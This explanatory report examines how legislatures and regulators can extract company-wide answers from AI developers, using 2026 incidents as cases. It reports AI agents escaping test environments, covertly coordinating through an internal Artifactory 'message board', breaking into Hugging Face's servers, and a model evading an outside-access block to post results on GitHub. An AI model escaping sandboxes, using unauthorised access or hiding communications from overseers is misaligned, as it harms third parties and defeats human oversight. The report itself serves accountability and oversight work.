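# Getting reliable company-wide answers from AI developers in official inquiries

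## How a company can give a wrong answer without anyone lying

In an official inquiry, a legislature, regulator or prosecutor questions a company, with or without the power to compel an answer. The companies that build the most capable AI models faced a run of such inquiries in 2026. In July and August, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Meta each disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' computer systems, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* recounts. Officials wanted to know what had happened, when each company found out and whether it had happened before.

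An AI developer has many teams, and knowledge is divided between them by secrecy rules, by organisation or by accident. Because of this compartmentalization, the people who could each answer part of a question may never have shared what they know. Some of the facts are in computer logs that nobody has read. An inquiry needs a company-wide answer, one that reflects what all parts of the company know or can reasonably find out. But people question a company as if it were a person with one memory, and the inquiry usually gets what one speaker knows, which can be wrong even if the speaker is careful and honest.

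### Four kinds of wrong answer

In one invented case, a developer runs a test in March of an unreleased AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. While looking for a file it needs, the agent gets out of its test environment and logs in to a university's server with a password it found online. In June a parliamentary committee questions the developer's policy director, and the chair asks, "Has any of your models ever entered somebody else's computer system without permission?"

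Suppose first that an engineer noticed the login in March and emailed the director about it. If the director remembers the email and answers, "No, never," the director is lying.

Now suppose the engineer told only the head of the testing team, who told no one else. The director gives the same answer, "No, never," and believes it. The director's manner and inbox would not reveal the error, because the director has nothing to hide.

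In another version, the director knows about the login and replies, "No model that we offer to the public has ever done that." This is true because the agent had not been released. The chair takes the answer as a no and moves on. The director may have narrowed the question without meaning to, since someone who deals with products all day may take "your models" to mean the products.

Finally, suppose that nobody noticed the login, which is recorded among the logs of many thousands of test runs. The director conscientiously asks every team before the hearing and tells the chair, "We checked with everyone, and it has not happened." Everyone consulted was sincere, but the answer was wrong. The director could accurately have said, "No team knows of a case," though that would have reassured the chair less.

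The last version is close to real events. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported in July 2026 that it had found three incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet. In a letter to the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Casar, Ramirez and other House members (2026) complained that the company had failed to detect these attacks for months. During those months, an Anthropic spokesperson could have honestly denied that any such incident had occurred. Some members of Congress evidently had this kind of gap in mind when they wrote to OpenAI that August. The last of their 23 questions, according to The Next Web, was what the company still did not know.

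Criminal law mainly targets deliberate falsehoods. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a guide to the US federal statutes, explains that perjury requires a wilful falsehood under oath, so a witness who is wrong through confusion, mistake or faulty memory has not committed it. A broader statute, section 1001 of Title 18, needs no oath, but prosecutors must still show that the speaker knew the statement was false, or elected not to know, and intended to deceive. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter. Because electing not to know can count as knowledge, a director who tells engineers to keep incident reports away from the policy team is more exposed to prosecution than one whom nobody thought to tell.

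The Supreme Court considered a true but narrow answer in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company was seeking an arrangement with its creditors. Asked about personal Swiss bank accounts, he replied that his company had had an account in Zurich. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous court, was willing to assume that Bronston meant to mislead, but the court reversed his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true and one more question could have exposed the evasion.

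That protection has limits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived note for prosecutors, cites a 1991 appeals ruling that an answer that responds to the question and is false on its face stays false even if the witness can supply unstated premises that would make it true. The director who specified "offer to the public" can rely on *Bronston*, but one who simply said "no" and later claimed to have meant only public models would have a much weaker defence.

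So the threat of prosecution does little about most of these errors. The uninformed director needed someone to collect the facts beforehand. The narrow answer needed a follow-up question, and only a search of the logs would have found the login everyone had missed.

### Who holds which facts

Developers are organised differently, and in a small one, one person may do several of these jobs. The table is a rough composite of where an inquiry can expect to find information.

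| Team | What it is likely to know | What it may well not know |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | How it built the model, what the training rewarded, odd behaviour during training runs | Whether that behaviour amounts to a breach or triggers a duty to report |
| Evaluation | Test designs, scores, which safeguards were off during a test | What the model did beyond the test environment |
| Security | Alerts, network records, outages, misused passwords | Why a model acted as it did, or which experiment it belonged to |
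| Safety | Studies of deceptive or unwanted behaviour, monitoring results, the written case that a model is safe | Incidents that other teams filed as ordinary technical faults |
| Policy | What the company has told governments and what officials care about | Technical events that nobody has yet summarised for it |
| Legal | Contracts, reporting duties, notices to victims, orders to preserve records | Events that nobody has flagged as a legal problem |
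| Executives | Release decisions, budgets, incidents that staff escalated | Details that dropped out of the summaries |
| Board | Periodic reports on major risks | Whatever management has not put before it |

Teams within a company can see the same event differently. The security team might see the agent's login to the university as an odd outbound connection, the evaluation team might see a suspiciously good test score, and a researcher might see a trick that the agent had picked up in training. Each observation is accurate, but no one can say "our model broke into a university" until somebody combines them and recognises what happened. OpenAI's technical report on its models' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes a similar gap. An internal team had seen related activity in May, but in early July its significance was not apparent to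 the leaders responsible for incident response.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts a developer's information into four kinds. Structural information covers policies and organisation charts, and procedural information covers internal reports and system documentation. Operational information includes incident records and interviews with staff, and technical information includes logs, code and test results. A witness at a hearing tends to be familiar with the policies and reports, but the evidence of whether a particular incident took place is usually in the incident records and logs.

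Many large companies employ internal auditors to look across all of this. They examine the organisation's controls, report directly to the board and are meant to have unrestricted access to company information. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checked AI developers as a whole in this way, though outside evaluators tested particular model abilities and safeguards, and security certifications covered some other areas. If that is still true of a given developer, an official who asks who knows the whole story may find that nobody there has that job.

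### Why the witness is often far from the facts

Inquiries call for senior witnesses. Casar and colleagues wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to answer under oath. This is reasonable because a chief executive can commit the company to a remedy and take the blame for a failure, while the engineer who read the logs cannot.

Companies also consider rank and publicity when they choose witnesses. When an Australian parliamentary inquiry heard from AI developers in October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and the company sent its chief strategy officer. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, took the officer's seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing ties with the government, and noted that Altman would have attracted more coverage. Neither seniority nor publicity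 has much to do with who in the company knew what. Anthropic sent its head of safeguards, who is probably closer to the technical record but must also rely on colleagues for most of it.

A chief executive learns about an incident from summaries, and each summary leaves something out. "The agent logged in to a server we don't own" can become "unexpected network activity during a test" one level up, and "a testing issue, now resolved" by the time it reaches the chief executive. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Policy staff are even further removed from the incident, since they tend to hear about it only after somebody has decided that governments need to know.

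A better-placed witness would not always have helped. OpenAI's officer told the Australian hearing that the company was reviewing its agents' testing as far back as November 2025. Until that review finished, no employee could have given a complete answer.

### What outsiders cannot see

An internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model it built, whether or not it ever releases the model. Staff may have it write code, run experiments, produce training data or test other models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

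Outsiders can learn about a public product from customer complaints, research, press coverage and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal deployment generates no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. They describe the problem as circular, because overseers need information that they could compel only through oversight. An official can hardly demand a model's logs without knowing that the model exists. The internal version may also be riskier than the public one. Companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which are built to comply with any request, and they may give an internal system the power to change code or start training runs.

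The early report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Later that year, California and New York passed laws that require large developers to send regulators summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for independently checking those summaries.

Even the term "internal deployment" has no settled definition, which makes it easier for companies to answer narrowly. Kwon and Casper count systems that are already in use and available only inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. The August letter to OpenAI included a question about how many times in the past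 year an internally deployed model had taken unauthorised action outside its boundaries. Depending on the definition, a company could give two different true numbers, and a model that broke out while still being tested might not be counted in either.

### Whose knowledge, and under what obligation

Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Need for Personal Knowledge*, allows an ordinary witness in a US federal court to testify only about matters they personally know about. According to the drafters' note, a witness testifying about an event that the senses can perceive must have had the chance to observe it and must have actually observed it. The policy director in the invented case has personal knowledge of some emails and some meetings. "What the company knows" is shorthand for what its employees remember and what its records contain. When the director says "I am not aware of any such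 incident," the answer covers only what the director knows, although most listeners will take it as a statement about the company.

Litigators have struggled with this problem for decades. Beisner (2017), a lawyer writing for the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute, describes "bandying", in which one company officer after another denied knowing something that somebody in the organisation clearly knew. A 1970 federal rule addressed this by requiring the company to name and prepare a witness to speak for it. The collective knowledge doctrine, a theory of corporate liability, goes further and treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know.

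An answer also depends on what the questioner can compel. A voluntary letter is a request, so a company can ignore it or reply only in part. House members' letters to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 set a deadline of 24 August, but minority-party members cannot compel a witness. A briefing, usually an informal session with officials or their staff, is often voluntary too. A subpoena is a legal order to appear or to hand over documents, with penalties for refusal. Some agencies can issue a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit begins. A deposition is questioning under oath outside the courtroom, with a transcript.

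A subpoena compels a person to appear or hand over files, while an oath exposes a witness who lies to a perjury charge, with up to five years in prison under US federal law. Lying without an oath can also be a crime under section 1001, which has the same usual maximum. In congressional investigations, section 1001 applies when the inquiry is conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, so it may not cover a reply to a letter from a group of individual members.

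The oath also puts more legal pressure on the speaker than on the company. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have convicted corporations under section 1001 but rarely, if ever, of perjury. A witness who could go to prison has good reason to keep to personal knowledge, so a sworn answer may be more truthful but cover less of the company.

### One answer from a divided company

Inquiries want one answer from someone they can hold to it, but developers have reasons to organise themselves so that few people could give one. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to get round them, and details of computing budgets or new training runs would interest competitors. Charnock and colleagues treat both as legitimate concerns about disclosure. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can retrain and reconnect internal systems continuously, without the fixed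 versions that customers demand, so an answer that took three weeks to assemble may describe a system that has since changed. Gomez and colleagues add that frequent audits slow down the development and safety teams.

Beisner's letter argues the companies' side by quoting legal scholars who object that an organisation is a collection of people with no single memory, and that the relevant facts may be spread across dozens of present and former employees and thousands of pages. He was writing for a business lobby that wanted to limit the 1970 rule, but the description is fair and fits an AI developer well. It is less convincing as a reason for officials to accept less than a company-wide answer, because the company chose how to divide its teams and can send someone to question each of them, which a committee cannot do.

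That creates a security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest ways to limit this risk with auditors, including tiers of access, time limits and "clean rooms" (controlled settings for examining sensitive material). The same methods could be applied to a person preparing a company-wide answer, but that person will still see more of the company's secrets than almost anyone else in it, and so will still be a security risk.

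## Find out where the knowledge sits: OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion is an unusually well-documented case of staff holding pieces of an answer that their leaders lacked. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, to measure how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. Agents running on the two models got out of the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is mainly about what the agents did, but it also gives a few dates on which someone at the company noticed something. An inquiry can use those dates to work out whom it would have needed to ask.

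### What staff knew, and when

OpenAI ran an internal service called Artifactory, from which agents could download software packages without going on the internet. In May, agents working on separate tasks began using it as a message board to leave notes for one another. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of prohibited internet access. OpenAI does not name the team in its report or say whom the team told.

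The sighting seems to have changed little. According to Willison's timeline of a later talk by OpenAI's researchers, the company began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents that set up a second message board in July had trained while the first board and the internet access were available.

On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's entry points to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

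Artifactory crashed late on 4 July under the load of agent activity. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and the company told the software's maker about the flaw. When hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed, although on-call responders had identified it eight days before the crash investigation. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point."

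Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, based on Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, instead puts the companies' first communication at about 20 July. Both accounts could be right if the customer enquiry went to a support desk and never reached Wolf, though neither company has offered that explanation.

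On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity, but they at first saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to recognise what its own models had done. It announced its responsibility on 21 July.

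### The same question on five dates

Suppose a committee had asked an OpenAI spokesperson, "Have your models reached outside systems without permission?" The spokesperson is honest and checks with the leaders responsible for incident response before answering. Nobody asked this question at the time, so the answers below are inferences from OpenAI's chronology.

| Date | Likely honest answer | Who could have corrected it |
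|---|---|---|
| 26 May | "No." | The internal team that had seen disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | "No." | The same team, with help from the on-call responders who had seen agents moving through the network |
| 5 July | "No. We are dealing with a compromise of an internal server." | The same two groups, if somebody had put their observations together |
| 17 July | "No. We are asking Hugging Face whether its break-in affected our data." | The May team on internet access in general; on Hugging Face, probably nobody, because the evidence was in logs and files that staff had not yet connected |
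| 20 July | "Yes, probably. We think our models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in." | Nobody yet on the full extent, which needed a search of older runs |

According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, the true answer had been yes since at least 13 May. That day, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face access token (a kind of password) that somebody had left exposed online. On 26 May, other agents used more exposed tokens to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in, but the committee's question covered it.

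There is no sign that the internal team knew about the tokens. "Disallowed internet access" may mean only that an agent loaded a web page it should not have been able to load. So the team might not have been able to change the spokesperson's "no" to "yes", but it could have changed it to "Some agents got online when they shouldn't have, and we haven't checked where they went." A committee that heard this would have known to ask for the logs.

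Another group at OpenAI had its own case. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, describes a limited internal deployment of a model built for long tasks. Staff told the model to report some results only in Slack, the company's chat system. It spent about an hour getting around the block on outside access, then posted the results to a public code repository on GitHub. OpenAI suspended the model, but had resumed limited use several weeks before it disclosed the episode in July. The staff involved therefore probably knew of the episode by June. Whether the episode makes the answer yes depends on whose permission the committee meant. GitHub's users routinely propose changes to public projects, but OpenAI had told the model to keep the results in-house.

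More information came out after 20 July, so a spokesperson who told the committee on 21 July that it had happened only once would have been sincere but wrong. On 5 August, OpenAI's researchers disclosed that agents had compromised the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). The late-May sighting became public three weeks after that disclosure. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September a wider, still unfinished review had led OpenAI to notify dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models.

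### The checkpoint that was still running

After an incident, officials also want to know whether the company has contained the danger. OpenAI's staff reported that by 23 July they had shut down all workloads involving the research model's family. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff identified and shut down another checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at one stage of its training) from the same family, which was handling little traffic.

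Anyone who asked between those dates whether the models were off would probably have been told yes. In late July, The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reported, citing OpenAI, that the model had been "mothballed". Everyone in charge may well have believed that.

This was a counting error. A training run can leave many checkpoints, which researchers can copy, train further and run under other names, but officials talk about "the model" as if it were one machine with one switch. OpenAI has not explained why it missed this checkpoint. Low traffic is a plausible reason, because a search that started with the busiest workloads would reach it last. Whoever was using the checkpoint presumably knew it was running, but may not have known that it belonged to the quarantined family.

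An official who hears "we have shut them all down" should therefore ask how the company counted. A list compiled by emailing team leaders will omit any models they have forgotten. The company would do better to compare the models it has in storage with those running on its computers and with records of who has recently had access. If these records disagree, the company does not yet know whether it has shut down every model.

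### Why the pieces stayed apart

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits which staff may know about sensitive algorithms and new products. During the development of its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. This protects secrets from competitors and spies, but a responder may see strange network traffic without being allowed to know which model produced it. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI does not cite secrecy as a reason for the missed warnings, and how much it contributed is unknown.

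Fear of breaking the secrecy rules can also keep people quiet. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of these, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that examined part of the incident with Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that, according to the three employees, the dismissals had made current staff "afraid to speak". Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Whoever is right, two people who knew the investigation well have left, and a witness preparing to speak for the company can no longer count on reaching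 them.

Safety and security staff also look for different things. On 5 July responders treated the trouble with Artifactory as a security problem, and their work was sensible by that standard. They closed a known route to administrator access, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Rebuilding it also wiped the message board. A specialist in AI alignment, the study of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, would have wanted to know why separate agents were cooperating, and might have kept the tests off until they found out. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue".

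The division affects what a company tells an inquiry. OpenAI now uses the term "agent spam" for cases in which its models post material on other people's websites, and describes this as behaviour outside the traditional security categories. A company could answer a request for "all security incidents" in good faith and leave out every such case.

Another question was who had to tell whom. The on-call staff on 27 June advised against stopping the test, and OpenAI's later promise to clarify "decision rights" suggests that it was unclear who should make such a choice. The company published two slightly different admissions on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" and accepted that weaknesses in escalation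 contributed to the incident. An inquiry should hold OpenAI to the stronger admission in the post.

Some warnings did reach top executives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent them months before the intrusion, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to the passage quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Compartmentalization does not explain this. An executive who had read those emails could still have denied knowing of any incident, but could not fairly have implied that OpenAI was watching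 closely enough to be sure that none had occurred.

In the same investigation, staff told the newspaper that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes safety reports seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. If the staff are right, a committee asking about security decisions should call Brockman or Stuckey as well as Altman.

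Once a company recognises an incident, its lawyers often take over. OpenAI's response involved outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. US law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and often the work of experts who help them. It does not protect the underlying facts, so an official can still ask an engineer what they saw on 26 May, even if the engineer has since told a lawyer. A continuing investigation also gives executives a reason to put off answering. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Brockman avoided questions about the intrusion at a press event on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating it.

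Legal control can help an inquiry find people with a company-wide view. OpenAI says its response drew on teams from across the company and reported regularly to executives. The people who ran that response probably knew more about it than anyone else there, so an inquiry would benefit from identifying them early.

### Earlier gaps at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had the same problem years earlier. Helen Toner, a former director, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board did not know in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman disagreed with her recollection. If Toner is right, and a regulator had asked a director about upcoming releases just before the release of ChatGPT, the director would have left out the most important one.

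A test in India shows that even a large and experienced company can issue a wrong denial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 using an early version of GPT-4, without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft's spokesperson at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed it. Because OpenAI made the model, Microsoft deployed it, and the two companies shared the safety board, an inquiry that questioned only one of them could easily have missed what happened.

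Information sometimes reaches a company's leaders but not the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the company told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, because it reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no ties to a government. Almost any employee could have answered officials' questions about the breach, but officials needed a reason to ask.

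### OpenAI's explanation and its remedies

OpenAI's main explanation for 2026 is that the behaviour was new. It writes that agents can act in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this behaviour can take specialists from several teams. This explanation has some merit. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and a responder who finds odd notes in a software store would not naturally suspect an organised attack.

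Novelty better explains why people misjudged the notes than why the leaders did not hear about them. The responders on 27 June had already recognised the message board and the movement through the network. Port sweeps and stolen administrator rights are also familiar problems for any security team. When WIRED asked why staff had not alerted the executives in charge, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier, and said it was working on coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The reason for the advice on 27 June is still missing, and an inquiry could find out who was on call and ask them for it.

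OpenAI plans to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It is also extending its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which had not covered the tests that led to the intrusion. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

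These measures should help warnings reach senior staff, and under the new rules someone would have been clearly responsible for the choice on 27 June. They do less for outsiders, because the plan does not make anyone responsible for assembling a company-wide answer and does not mention a central register of models and checkpoints. The new tools for finding and halting tests across the company might serve as a partial substitute.

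### Mapping the knowledge before asking

If the company cooperates, or the inquiry can require it to, staff can do much of the following before they draft any questions.

1. **Ask the company to preserve its records.** Chat messages and logs may not last long under a company's normal deletion rules. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about preserving evidence soon after it disclosed the intrusion, according to WIRED.

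2. **Get the organisation chart for the dates in question.** The current chart may hide a reorganisation. Staff should mark who ran each relevant team, who has since left and which projects were restricted, because an ordinary chart may not show a "tent".

3. **Get the on-call rota and the handover notes.** At OpenAI these might identify the people who looked at the 27 June alert and show what they told the next shift.

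4. **Request a model inventory drawn from the company's systems.** It should cover unreleased models, checkpoints and derivatives, with the team using each one and the date it last ran. The company should state when it made the list and which systems it searched.

5. **Collect incident tickets from every tracking system.** That includes research faults, outages and safety reports as well as security cases, and tickets that staff closed without action. An outage ticket for 4 July might look irrelevant until somebody reads it beside the port-sweep alert.

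6. **Put everything on one timeline.** For each event, the staff should write down who saw it, whom they told and what they thought it was. Where the second entry is blank, as it is for the team that saw agents online in late May, the inquiry has found somebody to question. Each draft question can then go through a simple check: which team could prove the expected answer wrong, and has anyone asked it?

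## Choose a legal power that reaches the whole company

Investigators who know which teams to ask still need a way to make the company answer. US officials have several, and the most important difference here is whether an individual or the company must answer. A witness answering personally only has to say what they know, whereas a company has to gather the information from its staff.

The table applies that test to the main instruments. State laws vary, so the last row is a generalisation.

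| Instrument | Who can issue it | Who owes the answer | Under oath? | What it reaches | Enforcement and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's letter | Any member of Congress | Nobody | No | Whatever the company offers | None; the deadline is only a request |
| Committee request | A committee, usually through its chair | Nobody, unless a subpoena follows | Usually not | Briefings, documents, voluntary interviews | The threat of a subpoena |
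| Congressional subpoena for documents | A committee, or a chair acting for it | The company or a named person | Not usually | Existing records, including logs | Contempt vote or lawsuit; months, sometimes years |
| Congressional subpoena for testimony | The same | A named person | Usually | What that person knows | The same |
| Committee deposition | A committee with deposition authority | A named person | Yes | The same knowledge, in more detail | The same |
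| Federal Trade Commission civil investigative demand | One commissioner, under a Commission resolution | The company or a named person | Yes | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony | Court order, then contempt; about a month to comply, longer if the company objects |
| Federal Trade Commission section 6(b) order | The Commission | The company | If the Commission requires it | Written reports and answers | Court order; each order sets its own deadline |
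| State attorney general's demand | The attorney general, under state law | Usually the company | Often | Documents, often answers and testimony | State court; timing varies |

### Congress usually gets one person's answer

When House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, only Speaker Mike Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule a hearing. The Next Web counted only one formal committee request at the time, made on 3 August, when the House Homeland Security Committee asked Altman for a briefing. A committee request carries more weight than a member's letter because the committee may follow it with a subpoena, but the company can decline until the committee issues one.

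Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. They take over the subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Some of the members who wrote in August may then be able to subpoena the information they could previously only request.

Congressional committees will find it hard to get a company-wide answer at a hearing. A congressional subpoena for testimony normally names an individual, and Congress has no general counterpart to Rule 30(b)(6), the 1970 federal civil rule under which a company must name and prepare a witness. When House committees looked into the chipmaker Nvidia's compliance with export controls, they scheduled interviews with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 1 December and its general counsel, Tim Teter, for 2 December. Two people that senior can answer many questions,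 but interviewing them does not by itself oblige Nvidia to ask its sales staff what they know.

A committee deposition has the same weakness. Staff lawyers can question a witness for hours, while members at a hearing get only short turns, so a deposition is good for exposing an answer that is true but too narrow. Longer questioning does little with a witness who does not have the information, such as a policy director who has never heard of an agent's login to a university.

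A committee can subpoena documents from the company itself, including logs that nobody has read. The committee then has to read them, and few committees have enough staff for a review like the one Anthropic did of its evaluation runs. A document subpoena also does not normally require the company to explain in writing what its records mean.

Enforcing a congressional subpoena is slow. If a company refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also ask a court to order compliance. House subpoenas expire when a Congress ends, so a company that objects late in the two-year term may be able to delay until then.

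For these reasons committees mostly negotiate, and a chair can negotiate for things the rules do not provide. For example, the chair might offer to interview fewer executives if the company sends a witness prepared on a written list of topics. If the company refuses, it risks a subpoena for each executive.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can require

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is better equipped. It can issue civil investigative demands under 15 U.S.C. § 57b-1, and it sets out much of the procedure in its own rule, 16 CFR 2.7. The statute defines a "person" to include a corporation, so the FTC can address a demand to OpenAI as well as to Altman.

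The Commission first passes a resolution authorising compulsory demands in investigations of a particular type of misconduct. A commissioner must personally sign each demand, which has to describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken.

The company must normally meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss how it will comply. It has to make available people who know its information systems and the requested material, according to the FTC's *Comments of the Staff* (2018), which describe the agency's practice in consumer cases. With an AI developer, this meeting may be the most valuable part of the investigation, because staff can find out which logs exist, how long the company keeps them and which teams record incidents in which systems before anyone settles on a search that omits some of those logs or systems.

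The company must then answer each written question "separately and fully in writing under oath", unless it objects and gives reasons. Somebody responsible for the answer also swears to a certificate that the company has submitted all the required information in its "possession, custody, control, or knowledge". A similar certificate covers documents. The signatory swears to the company's information as well as their own. That includes logs nobody has read, so the policy director could not properly sign after checking only one inbox.

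The certificate is weaker in practice than its wording suggests. The FTC's staff wrote in 2018 that they knew of no case in which the agency had alleged a false certificate after a company searched reasonably and later found more documents. This seems fair, since otherwise no large company could safely sign. But it means a certificate is only as reliable as the company's search, so investigators should also use the demand to ask how the company searched.

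The FTC's rule on testimony closely follows Rule 30(b)(6). The agency lists the matters it wants to examine "with reasonable particularity", and the company must designate one or more people in advance to testify about them. Under the rule, their testimony "shall be binding upon the entity".

An FTC investigator questions the witness in private, under oath and with a transcript. The witness can bring a lawyer, but can refuse a question only by claiming a legal right or privilege, such as the privilege against self-incrimination. Afterwards the witness may change the transcript in form or substance, and the investigator records each change and the reason for it. This suits a company with divided knowledge, because a witness who learns from a colleague that an answer was wrong can formally correct it, and the FTC can see why it changed.

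Civil Rule 30(b)(6) and the cases interpreting it offer a possible standard for how thoroughly the company must prepare this witness. In 2018 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending and has a rule nearly identical to the FTC's, asked whether it should expressly apply the standards of Rule 30(b)(6). FTC staff advised the Bureau to keep its wording and say publicly that it would follow the civil rule and those cases. They advised against incorporating the civil rule by reference because that could leave doubt about how it applied. The staff's advice does not bind the Commission, but an FTC investigator could cite it to a company that sent an unprepared witness.

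The FTC can also order companies to file reports or answer questions in writing under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It uses these orders mostly to study an industry, and it does not need to suspect a particular company of anything. A 6(b) order is addressed to the company and can require answers under oath, but it does not provide a witness who can take follow-up questions. In investigations of unfair or deceptive practices, the U.S. Code requires the FTC to exercise its section 6 powers through the civil investigative demand procedure. A 6(b) order would suit a study of how every large developer keeps track of its internal deployments, but a civil investigative demand is the better choice when the FTC suspects that one of them has misled the public.

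### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC launched an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that by the end of September the investigation had extended to METR, which examined part of the Hugging Face incident.

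On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The demands sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The same person said the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to make top executives testify.

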